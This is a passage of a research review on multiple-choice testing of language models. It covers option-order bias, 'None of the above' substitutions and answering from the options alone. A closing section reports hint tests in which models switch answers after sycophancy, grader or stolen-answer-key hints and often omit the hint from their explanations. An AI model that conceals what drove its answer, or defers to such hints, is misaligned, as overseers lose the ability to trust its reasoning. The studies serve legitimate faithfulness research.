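2. For each sampled question, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every letter has labelled every option once, so the beliefs add the same amount to each letter's average. Any difference between the averages comes from the prior, which softmax turns back into probabilities.
3. Average these priors over the sample.
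4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to one.

PriDe does not need the correct answers for any of these steps. As an example of the last step, suppose a model's prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and on a two-option question it gives A a probability of 0.56 and B 0.44. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.56 / 0.6 = 0.93 for A and 0.44 / 0.4 = 1.10 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, so the answer changes from A to B. The model favoured A slightly less on this question than it usually does, and PriDe treats that as evidence for B.

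With a 5 per cent sample and four options, the method takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times as much computation as asking each question once. It also needs the probability of each option letter. GPT-3.5 did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers.

PriDe applies the same average prior to every question, although the preference can be stronger on some questions than others. If the same model gave A 0.68 and B 0.32, dividing by the priors would give 1.13 for A and 0.80 for B, so A would still score higher. If the preference for A was unusually strong on that question, the correction would be too small.

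### What the corrections leave

Ok and colleagues compared these methods on tests with at least four options. In the table, the accuracy gap is how much a model's accuracy drops when every correct answer is moved from the model's best letter to its worst. A question counts as consistently wrong if the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation.

| Correction | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Accuracy gap (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in consistently wrong questions (points) |
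|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and its reverse | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal method narrowed the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only the reversal method made answers change much less often. PriDe mainly spread the changing answers more evenly over the letters. With PriDe, 15.4 per cent of model pairs swapped rank when the order of the options changed, the same as with no correction. The reversal method cut this to 10.6 per cent.

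When the reversal method stopped the answer from flipping, the model settled on a wrong option in about 39 per cent of cases. In nine out of ten of these errors, the model had already chosen that option most often across the orders. Averaging over a fixed set of orders can also make a wrong answer consistent. It always brings the flip rate to zero, because the calculation is the same whichever order the user started with.

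Another approach is to train the model. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that match the model's most frequent choice across orderings. Rewarding agreement alone could reinforce a wrong answer that the model already favours.

### How much bias remains in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by moving all the correct answers in MMLU to each letter in turn. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the best and worst letter, with the models' thinking mode switched off. The Chinese and Arabic results come from a smaller set of translated questions.

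| Model | English, answer only | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning both reduce the bias. The English results support the conclusion about reasoning better than the one about size. When the models gave only an answer, DeepSeek-V4, the largest of the Chinese models, had a wider gap than Qwen3 32B. Several models with small gaps in English had large gaps in other languages.

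Worked examples in the prompt can add a bias of their own. With five of them and no step-by-step reasoning, the gap for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 1.6 to 10.1. (Researchers used this effect deliberately in 2023, when they made A the correct answer to every worked example.)

Li and colleagues describe models in thinking mode as almost immune to option order. However, they tested only two such models on multiple-choice questions, and one, DeepSeek-V4, had little bias even without thinking. Ku likewise found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on the LSAT accuracy of eight reasoning models. Both results are for overall accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change.

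Ok and colleagues asked three newer OpenAI models to answer 535 MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the individual answers across option orders. They also repeated one order to measure the ordinary variation between runs.

| Model | Answers that differed when the prompt was repeated | Answers that differed when the options were reordered | Flip rate over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
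| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated. Much of its 34.2 per cent flip rate after reordering may still be ordinary variation between runs, so that figure alone could greatly overstate its option-order bias.

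Step-by-step reasoning does not always reduce position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters made economic choices with and without it. The estimated position bias grew in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B it reversed direction and became stronger, from 0.31 to −1.14. The written reasoning may have rationalised a preference for a position instead of overcoming it.

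### Long proposals and sets of documents

Recent reasoning models are still sensitive to order when they compare long texts, a different task from answering an ordinary multiple-choice question. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, gave models pairs of nearly identical research proposals, typically about 1,050 words long. One proposal in each pair contained a planted flaw in its method, and the model had to choose the sounder one.

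Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 per cent of the individual comparisons but in both orders for only 43 per cent of the pairs. It therefore got about 46 per cent of the pairs right in just one order, since each of those pairs contributes one correct comparison out of two. For Claude Opus 5, that share was between 16 and 20 per cent. These shares are probably higher than for typical pairs, because the researchers had removed pairs that were easy for several models. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the reversals, but not why models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound proposal came first.

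The explanations changed along with the choices. A model wrote in one order that leaving certain failures out of a success rate "raises a red flag", but in the other that it solved the problem "perfectly". When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation correctly identified the planted flaw 92 per cent of the time. It could evidently recognise the flaw, but the order of the options determined whether it based its choice on that.

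Document order is a different problem because the model has to find information rather than choose between answers. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed that document's position in the list. In English, accuracy varied by 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models did worst when the document was in the middle, whereas on multiple-choice questions they generally did best when the correct option came first.

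### What an explanation based on content leaves out

Phi-3 Mini gave only letters in the radiator test. If it had also explained each choice by describing how radiators work, its explanations would have supported heat, electrical, solar and light energy in turn. Only the order of the options had changed, so order was one of the causes of its answers. An explanation that mentions only radiators would therefore be incomplete by the standard of Barez and colleagues, which requires all the critical causes.

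This applies to the correct answer too. "Radiators give off heat" is true and convincing, but the model chose A whatever option A said. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the model to choose heat again after a reordering, and would be wrong all three times.

Content did affect the answer, because heat was the only option that came close to being chosen over whatever was at A. An explanation that mentioned heat's advantage over the other kinds of energy could be partly faithful. A complete explanation would add that the model was biased towards A, and that this bias decided the answer whenever heat was in another position.

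Correcting the model's choice does not correct its explanation. If PriDe changed the answer in the second order from A to B, the user would get the right option, heat, but any explanation the model had already written for A would still be an argument that radiators give off electrical energy.

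## Which types of question expose the gaps, and why?

A question can be hard for several reasons, and each exposes a different weakness. The coat question gets harder if the shop makes five price cuts instead of two, because a model can make a mistake at more steps. It also gets harder if the price depends on a tax rule that few texts mention. Many models also do worse if "None of the above" replaces £54 in the list of options, although the arithmetic is the same.

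Changing a question's format is especially useful for judging explanations because the facts and reasoning needed to answer it stay the same. A model that reasons to its answer should still succeed, while one that relies on a shortcut may fail.

### Picking the option that fits best

The shortcut researchers suspect most often is picking the option that best fits the question, or looks most like a correct answer, without working out whether it is correct. For example, if the options for the coat include £95, a model can rule that one out without a calculation, because a sale does not raise prices.

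Let s(o) be a score for how well option o fits the question. The shortcut is then a simple rule:

choose the option with the highest s(o)

This rule always produces an answer, even when every option is wrong. To reject all of them, a model needs a standard t that an acceptable option has to reach:

choose the option with the highest s(o) if that score is at least t, and otherwise choose none of them

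When the correct option is listed and fits best, both rules lead to the same letter. The explanations may also look the same, since a model can pick £54 because it looks right and then write out the arithmetic. The rules lead to different answers when no listed option is right.

If models rely on fit, they should easily reject wrong options that fit badly. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) provides evidence of this in experiments that removed every correct choice from a list and added "none of the above". When the remaining choices were random ones from elsewhere in the dataset, the models picked "none of the above" for 93 to 100 per cent of the lists. When they were the question's own wrong options, the figure was 79 to 88 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and only 7 to 37 per cent on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models could evidently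 use the extra option, but they often chose a plausible wrong one instead. The court cases may also call for finer judgements, so plausibility may not explain the whole difference between the two datasets.

### When the right answer is "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and modified versions of those 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

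| Model | Correct, original form | Correct, modified form | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both forms, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. This assumes that a model that works out the right treatment will choose the last option when that treatment is missing. The "Something else" results for GPT-3.5 show that this final step can fail even when the reasoning is sound. Bedi and colleagues scored only the choices, so their results cannot distinguish pattern matching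 from a failure at the final step.

Medical questions also often ask for the most appropriate step, which is a comparison. In the paper's example, the correct option was "Reassurance", and with it removed, a doctor might still consider one of the remaining options the best available. The clinician rejected nearly a third of the questions, and a second clinician might have rejected more. The sample is also small. The limits of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on 74 questions, not 68.

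A model could also fail this test because it almost never chooses "none of the above". *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* reports how often models chose that option for images where it was right and for images where it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o chose it in only 9.5 to 27.3 per cent of the cases where it was right, depending on the prompt, and in fewer than 3 per cent of the others. OpenAI's o3 chose it in 45.5 per cent of the cases where it was right. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, so training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will use the option.

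The substitution can also change which model appears best. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models' scores after the substitution correlated at 0.869 with their original scores. Adding "All of the above" as a fifth option left the correlation at 0.990, but that option was never the correct answer, so the two changes are not equivalent.

Mancoridis and Hitzig had each model edit a question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then answer the edited question in a fresh prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of 0.16, so it is indistinguishable from chance. Some failures may come from the editing, since a model that accidentally left a valid option in the list would be right to choose it.

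### Three changes to the same medical questions

In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared several format changes on questions that the models had already answered correctly. They tested eight models on questions from four medical benchmarks. The five larger models, including o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received 100 questions that all five had got right. The three smaller models received questions that all eight had got right. The researchers ran each prompt five times and took the majority answer.

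In the first test, Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, then expanded the list to 26 by adding options from other questions. The larger models mostly kept their answers, although those without reasoning training lost some consistency with 26 options. The smaller models changed their answers far more. Wen and colleagues conclude that the smaller models had memorised answers, but option-order bias alone would produce the same result.

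The second test turned each question into a true/false question about a proposed answer. The smaller models were much more consistent on this test than after the shuffling, which suggests they had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it when choosing from a list.

The third test replaced the correct option with "None of the above", and every model became substantially inconsistent. When the researchers removed that option and instead told the model in the prompt to reply "None of the above" if no listed option was correct, most models did so less than 40 per cent of the time. Reasoning training usually improved consistency, but reduced it in the true/false test when the prompt left out the other options and in the third test when "None of the above" was not listed.

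These results probably understate the problem on the full benchmarks, because questions that several models all answer correctly tend to be easy. In the paper's table of original scores, o1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model have identical counts on three of the four benchmarks, probably because of a copying error.

### Questions with no valid option

A model may also choose a wrong option because the prompt tells it to choose something. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two wrong options and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". One question was 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4. A response counted as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. The table shows success rates on simple addition under three versions of the prompt. The last column gives accuracy when one of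 the two options was correct.

| Model | Prompt warns that the answer may be missing | No warning | Prompt insists on a choice | One option correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 39.0% | 41.8% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, before chat training | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
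| Qwen2-Math 7B, after chat training | 53.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o could do the addition, so it more likely failed because it followed the instruction to choose an option than because it didn't know the sum. The researchers also replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one. Here the letter shows only that the model followed the instruction, and an explanation defending "chair" as the sum would not describe why the model chose it.

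Scores depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Llama 3.1 405B scored 42.5 per cent on a set of sums with the original version, but averaged 80 per cent across six versions. Scores also rose when the researchers removed the instruction, and rose sharply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may have helped partly by letting the models write something other than a letter.

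Góral and colleagues blame the training that makes chat models helpful, and the results in the two Qwen rows support this explanation. The DeepSeekMath results complicate it. Those models scored between 92 and 99 per cent before chat training and between 12 and 42.5 per cent after training on instructions. They scored 100 per cent on all three versions after further training on human preferences, so the effect depends on what the training rewards.

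In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested newer models and let them abstain, so an invalid choice could not be explained as obedience to an instruction to pick an option. They deleted the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an invalid choice. They excluded questions where a remaining option might be equivalent to the deleted one, which left 1,118. They also separately analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

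| Model | Accuracy with the correct option listed | Invalid choices after its deletion | Invalid choices on questions the model had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

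Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally accurate on the original questions, but Claude made twice as many invalid choices. The last column matters most because it covers questions that the model had solved every time, so a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain the failures.

An invalid choice could still be a reasonable gamble under this scoring. A model whose result is not listed may have made a calculation error, so one of the listed options could be right. If the model assigns an option probability p of being right, the expected score for choosing it is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. With a penalty of c points, the threshold is c / (4 + c). Kim and Jung tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, which give thresholds of 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33 if the reward stayed at 4. The rate of invalid choices barely changed, so the models do not seem to have been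 choosing based on expected score.

The wording of the instruction mattered more. When the prompt stated the penalty but did not mention that every option might be invalid, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of invalid choices on questions it had always solved rose from 9.1 to 31.2 per cent. The subject may also make a difference. On 340 general MMLU questions, GPT-5 mini made invalid choices on 42.2 per cent of those it had always solved, compared with 12.8 per cent in mathematics. A missing answer is easy to notice when a calculated value is either in the list or not, while a wrong option in history or law may be partly true. But the two sets also differ in their number of options and in how certain it is that the remaining options are wrong.

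A model's confidence may not indicate that the correct option is missing. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) compared the confidence of six video models before and after removing the correct option, and found that the two distributions largely overlapped. When "None of the above" was available, the models usually gave it a probability close to zero.

### Ruling out the wrong options

Explanations often go through the options and dismiss all but one. This is persuasive only if the model can recognize a wrong option, which is a different skill from picking the best one. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested this skill on questions with one correct and one incorrect option. A consistent model asked for the correct option, and separately for the incorrect one, should name a different option each time. They posed both versions to GPT-3.5 and to models from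 the Llama 2 and Falcon families, with ten worked examples in each prompt, on 500 questions from each of four science and common-sense datasets.

Every model was less accurate on every dataset when it had to name the incorrect option instead of the correct one. Random variation does not explain the conflict between direct answers and eliminations. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on one science dataset, its direct answers agreed with each other 96.8 per cent of the time across repeated prompts, but agreed with its eliminations only 81.4 per cent of the time. In a sample of failed eliminations, most explanations contained a reasoning error or argued that an option was correct when the task was to show that it was wrong.

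Balepur and colleagues suggest that training text contains many more justifications of correct answers than of incorrect ones. The gap narrowed as models got larger, so it may be much smaller in current models. They left out arithmetic because ruling out a wrong answer there requires working out the right one. For example, showing that £52 is the wrong price for the coat requires calculating that the right price is £54.

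Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested whether models treat the option they choose as the only correct one. To exclude option-order bias, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. In one test, they asked the model about each option separately, as a true/false question. In another, they replaced the correct option with "None of the above". The table gives results on MMLU questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

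| Model | Accepted the correct option as true | Rejected an incorrect option as false | Chose "None of the above" when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |

GPT-4o ruled out single wrong options 73 per cent of the time. If its three judgements on each question were independent, it would rule out all three wrong options on 39 per cent of questions (0.73³). Mistakes probably cluster on the same questions, so the true figure is likely to be higher, but it cannot exceed 73 per cent. On many of the questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly, it would therefore also have accepted at least one wrong option.

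A tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this. Llama 3 70B said yes to 97 per cent of the true statements and 58 per cent of the false ones, much as Gemma answered "True" to nearly everything in the arithmetic tests. This tendency does not affect the "None of the above" results, although a tendency to avoid such options would. Wang and colleagues report that models were 84 to 99 per cent as confident in a wrong option as in the right one, but that comparison includes only wrong options the model had accepted, so it does not measure confidence in wrong options generally.

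*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a benchmark score depends on having only a few options to compare. The researchers pooled the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list, then had the model match each question to an answer. Five questions with four options each make a list of 20. A model that recognises the correct answer should still find it, even among many more plausible alternatives. The researchers call the accuracy lost through pooling the "elimination credit".

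On questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5 to 92.3 per cent, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 70.4 to 46.7 per cent. The plausible alternatives caused the loss, not the length of the list. When the researchers kept the list equally long but filled it with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the original multiple-choice version. The name "elimination credit" may still be too strong, because a model that judges every option on its merits, but imperfectly, will also make more mistakes when more of the options are plausible.

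Eltahir and colleagues then deleted two of the five correct answers from each list and told the models that a question might have no answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 17 per cent of the questions whose answer was missing, and Qwen3 8B answered nearly all of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were equally accurate on the remaining questions, at about 75 per cent, but they answered 28 and 70 per cent of the unanswerable ones respectively. In ordinary multiple-choice versions with "none of these" as an option, every model answered fewer of the unanswerable questions, but ten of the eleven also declined more of the answerable ones. All the models used little or no reasoning, which may have made their results worse.

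### Answering without the question

If an option can look correct by itself, a model may not need the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested this on 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges. The models were given only the options and had to pick the one most likely to be correct. One hidden question asked what a child under 14 may do independently. Its options included "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the Civil Code, so a model familiar with the code could choose it without the question.

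Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the correct answer 38.3 per cent of the time, averaged over eight random orders of the options. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, whereas random guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one. Ovcharov discarded the questions that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of the eight attempts and tested other models on the remaining 8,128.

A model could beat 25 per cent on this test without reading the options if it favoured a position where correct answers were common. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score that each model's preference for certain positions would earn by itself:

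habit score = Σ (share of the model's answers at a position × share of correct answers at that position)

Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92 per cent of the questions, and A was correct for 29 per cent. Its habit score was 28.7 per cent, almost the same as its actual score.

| Model | Correct without the question | Habit score | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
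| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 24.0% | −0.3 |

In a second check on 400 questions, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy at each position is how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 1. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.01. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last position, but its accuracies still added up to 1.43, so it was also using the content.

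The exam has been public since July 2024, so the models might have remembered it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option, whose wording could not be worked out from the law, and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4 per cent, which suggests some exposure. However, when the question was removed, the models did no better on the items they could reproduce than on the others. Copying from statutes does not explain the results either, because searching Ukrainian legislation for the text of the options found the correct answer only 12.8 per cent of the time.

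The form of the options seems to matter more than the subject. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 per cent when given the options without the question, no better than chance. Two exams are not enough to establish a general rule, and Ovcharov did not test whether lawyers could also answer correctly from the options alone.

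These results cast doubt on explanations that cite the question. A model might choose "minor everyday transactions" because it recognises the legal phrase, then explain that the person is under 14 and that the law limits what they may do. Both statements would be true, but the person's age might have played no part in the choice. If the model chooses the same option when the question is hidden, it did not need the age, which its explanation presents as the deciding fact.

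A model that can pick the right option without the question, by recognising a phrase, may still apply the law when it can read the question, so its explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. On the sample of 400 questions, GPT-5.6 was right 52.4 per cent of the time without the question and 95.8 per cent of the time with it. It therefore needed the question to answer at least 43 per cent of the items correctly. For the other items, the scores do not establish whether it relied on the question or only on the options. A more direct test would keep the options but substitute a question with a different correct answer. If the model kept its original choice, it could not have based that choice on the question.

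### Is reasoning harder for models than recall?

Teachers often rank questions by the thinking they require, from recalling a fact to applying it in a new situation. If models mainly match patterns, they might do worse on questions that require more than recall. Results from exam studies in 2023 and 2024 conflict on this, partly because the studies measured different things.

*Is ChatGPT’s Knowledge and Interpretative Ability Comparable to First Professional MBBS* (Ghosh, Jindal and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on a biochemistry exam that 100 Indian medical students had taken. Each multiple-choice question was classed as either information or logical reasoning. *ChatGPT’s performance in German OB/GYN exams* (Riedel, Kaefinger and colleagues, 2023) compared general-knowledge questions with questions that described patients.

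| Exam | Recall or knowledge | Logical reasoning or patient case |
|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry (Ghosh and colleagues) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Gynaecology course (Riedel and colleagues) | 98 of 114 (86%) | 39 of 46 (85%) |
| German state exam (Riedel and colleagues) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 41 of 59 (69%) |

The biochemistry result is only weak evidence that ChatGPT struggles with reasoning. The gap between its two scores rests on a handful of questions, and if the two types were equally hard for it, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 17 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). ChatGPT also earned 80 per cent of the marks on written logical-reasoning questions, which does not suggest a general weakness. Logical-reasoning items were the only type on which the students' average, 12 out of 15, was higher than ChatGPT's score, but the student figures contain at least one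 error, since the paper reports marks of up to 18 on the 15-mark section.

Riedel and colleagues found no significant difference in ChatGPT's performance on knowledge and case questions in either exam. Difficulty had a large effect in the state exam, where ChatGPT got 51 of 60 easy questions right (85 per cent) and 20 of 38 difficult ones (53 per cent). The researchers called a question easy if more students than average had answered it correctly. One heading in the paper states the reverse result, but the text and table agree on these findings. Of ChatGPT's 26 errors on the course exam, the researchers traced 20 to wrong medical knowledge and 6 to ignoring or misusing details in the question.

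Riedel and colleagues also removed the options from the course's patient cases. ChatGPT got 33 of 41 right (80 per cent) without the options, compared with 39 of 46 (85 per cent) with them. It evidently did not depend much on comparing the options on these questions.

In *Assessing ChatGPT’s Mastery of Bloom’s Taxonomy Using Psychosomatic Medicine Exam Questions* (Herrmann-Werner, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 did better on questions that students found easier. The paper reports that the questions GPT-4 answered correctly had a "higher difficulty" than those it got wrong. The word "difficulty" can mislead in studies like this one, because in test theory a question's difficulty index is the share of examinees who answer it correctly, so a high index means an easy question. With a detailed prompt, the median index was 0.900 for GPT-4's correct answers and 0.705 for its wrong ones.

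The same researchers sorted the 68 faults in GPT-4's wrong answers by type of thinking, attributing 29 to remembering, 23 to understanding, 15 to applying and 1 to evaluating. In one case, GPT-4 diagnosed a disorder that requires two years of symptoms in a patient whose symptoms had lasted ten months, and its explanation never mentioned the time requirement. The researchers did not classify the questions themselves, so remembering may account for the most faults because more questions tested it, not because it is GPT-4's weakest skill.

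None of these studies counted reasoning steps. A long description of a patient may only require recognizing a familiar disease, while a one-line arithmetic question may need several calculations. Extra steps also do not always make a question harder, since Claude Sonnet 4 recovered on the longer logic problems.

For newer models, ordinary difficulty matters less. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four reasoning models on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, got 98.4 per cent of the easy questions right and 93.2 per cent of the difficult ones, a gap of about five points. Deleting the correct option in the mathematics test had a larger effect. GPT-5 then made an invalid choice on 10 per cent of the questions it had always solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19 per cent. The models and subjects differ, so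 the comparison is rough, but a high score on difficult questions does not mean that a model can tell when none of the options is right.

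## Do explanations mention the hints that changed the answer?

Researchers usually have to infer from patterns across many questions that a model favours an option because of its position or a familiar phrase. In a hint test, they introduce the cause themselves by adding a hint to the prompt.

### How the hint test works

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
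2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers the coat question correctly with B, £54. The researcher then adds that a professor of mathematics believes the answer is A, and the model switches to A, £52. The explanation fails the test if it only adds the two discounts to get 35 per cent, without mentioning the professor. It passes if it mentions that the professor's answer suggests adding the discounts.

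*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the measure formally. Let a₀ be the answer without the hint, a₁ the answer with it, and h the hinted option. A case counts if a₀ ≠ h and a₁ = h, and the score is

acknowledgment rate = (counted cases whose explanation names the hint) / (all counted cases)

If the researcher tests 200 questions, the model might keep its answer on 120, switch to some other option on 10, and switch to the hinted option on 70. If 28 of those 70 explanations mention the hint, the rate is 40 per cent. The other 130 questions don't count, because the hint didn't move the model to the hinted option.

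A high rate of mentioning the hint is only limited evidence that explanations are faithful. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation can mention the hint and still include steps that had no effect on the answer, or omit other important causes.

A 2023 experiment put the correct option in the same position throughout a prompt. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 per cent, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

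### Twelve models and six kinds of hint

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, ranging from 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions were 300 from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, at a temperature of 0, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

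One hint added no text and only moved the target option to position A. It produced 186 switches, which Young left out of the acknowledgment rates. The other five hints produced 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged from the thinking text whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

| Hint | Claim added to the prompt | Switches | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
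| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag labelled as the answer key contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. The rates differ partly because the models followed different hints. About three quarters of the DeepSeek model's switches came from the grader and unethical hints, which models acknowledge most often. If all five hints count equally, its rate falls to 74.6 per cent, while Seed's stays at about 40 per cent.

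Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to an expert or to an earlier answer because their training favours independent reasoning, and that the same training encourages them to flag something like a stolen answer key. The wording of the hints may be a simpler explanation. The unethical hint ended with an instruction to use the information, while the consistency hint told the model to reason independently, although it might want to consider its earlier response. A model that followed both instructions would openly cite the stolen key but present its answer after the consistency hint as its own work.

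Ordinary variation between runs could also lower the acknowledgement rate for consistency hints. If a model would have switched anyway, there was no influence for its explanation to mention. The 186 switches under the reordering hint give a rough upper limit on how many variation caused. If variation caused that many under the consistency hint, and none of those explanations acknowledged the hint, the rate among the remaining 464 cases would be about 50 per cent. The same correction would raise the sycophancy rate to about 59 per cent, so consistency hints would still have the lowest rate.

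### Do models suppress the hint in their answers?

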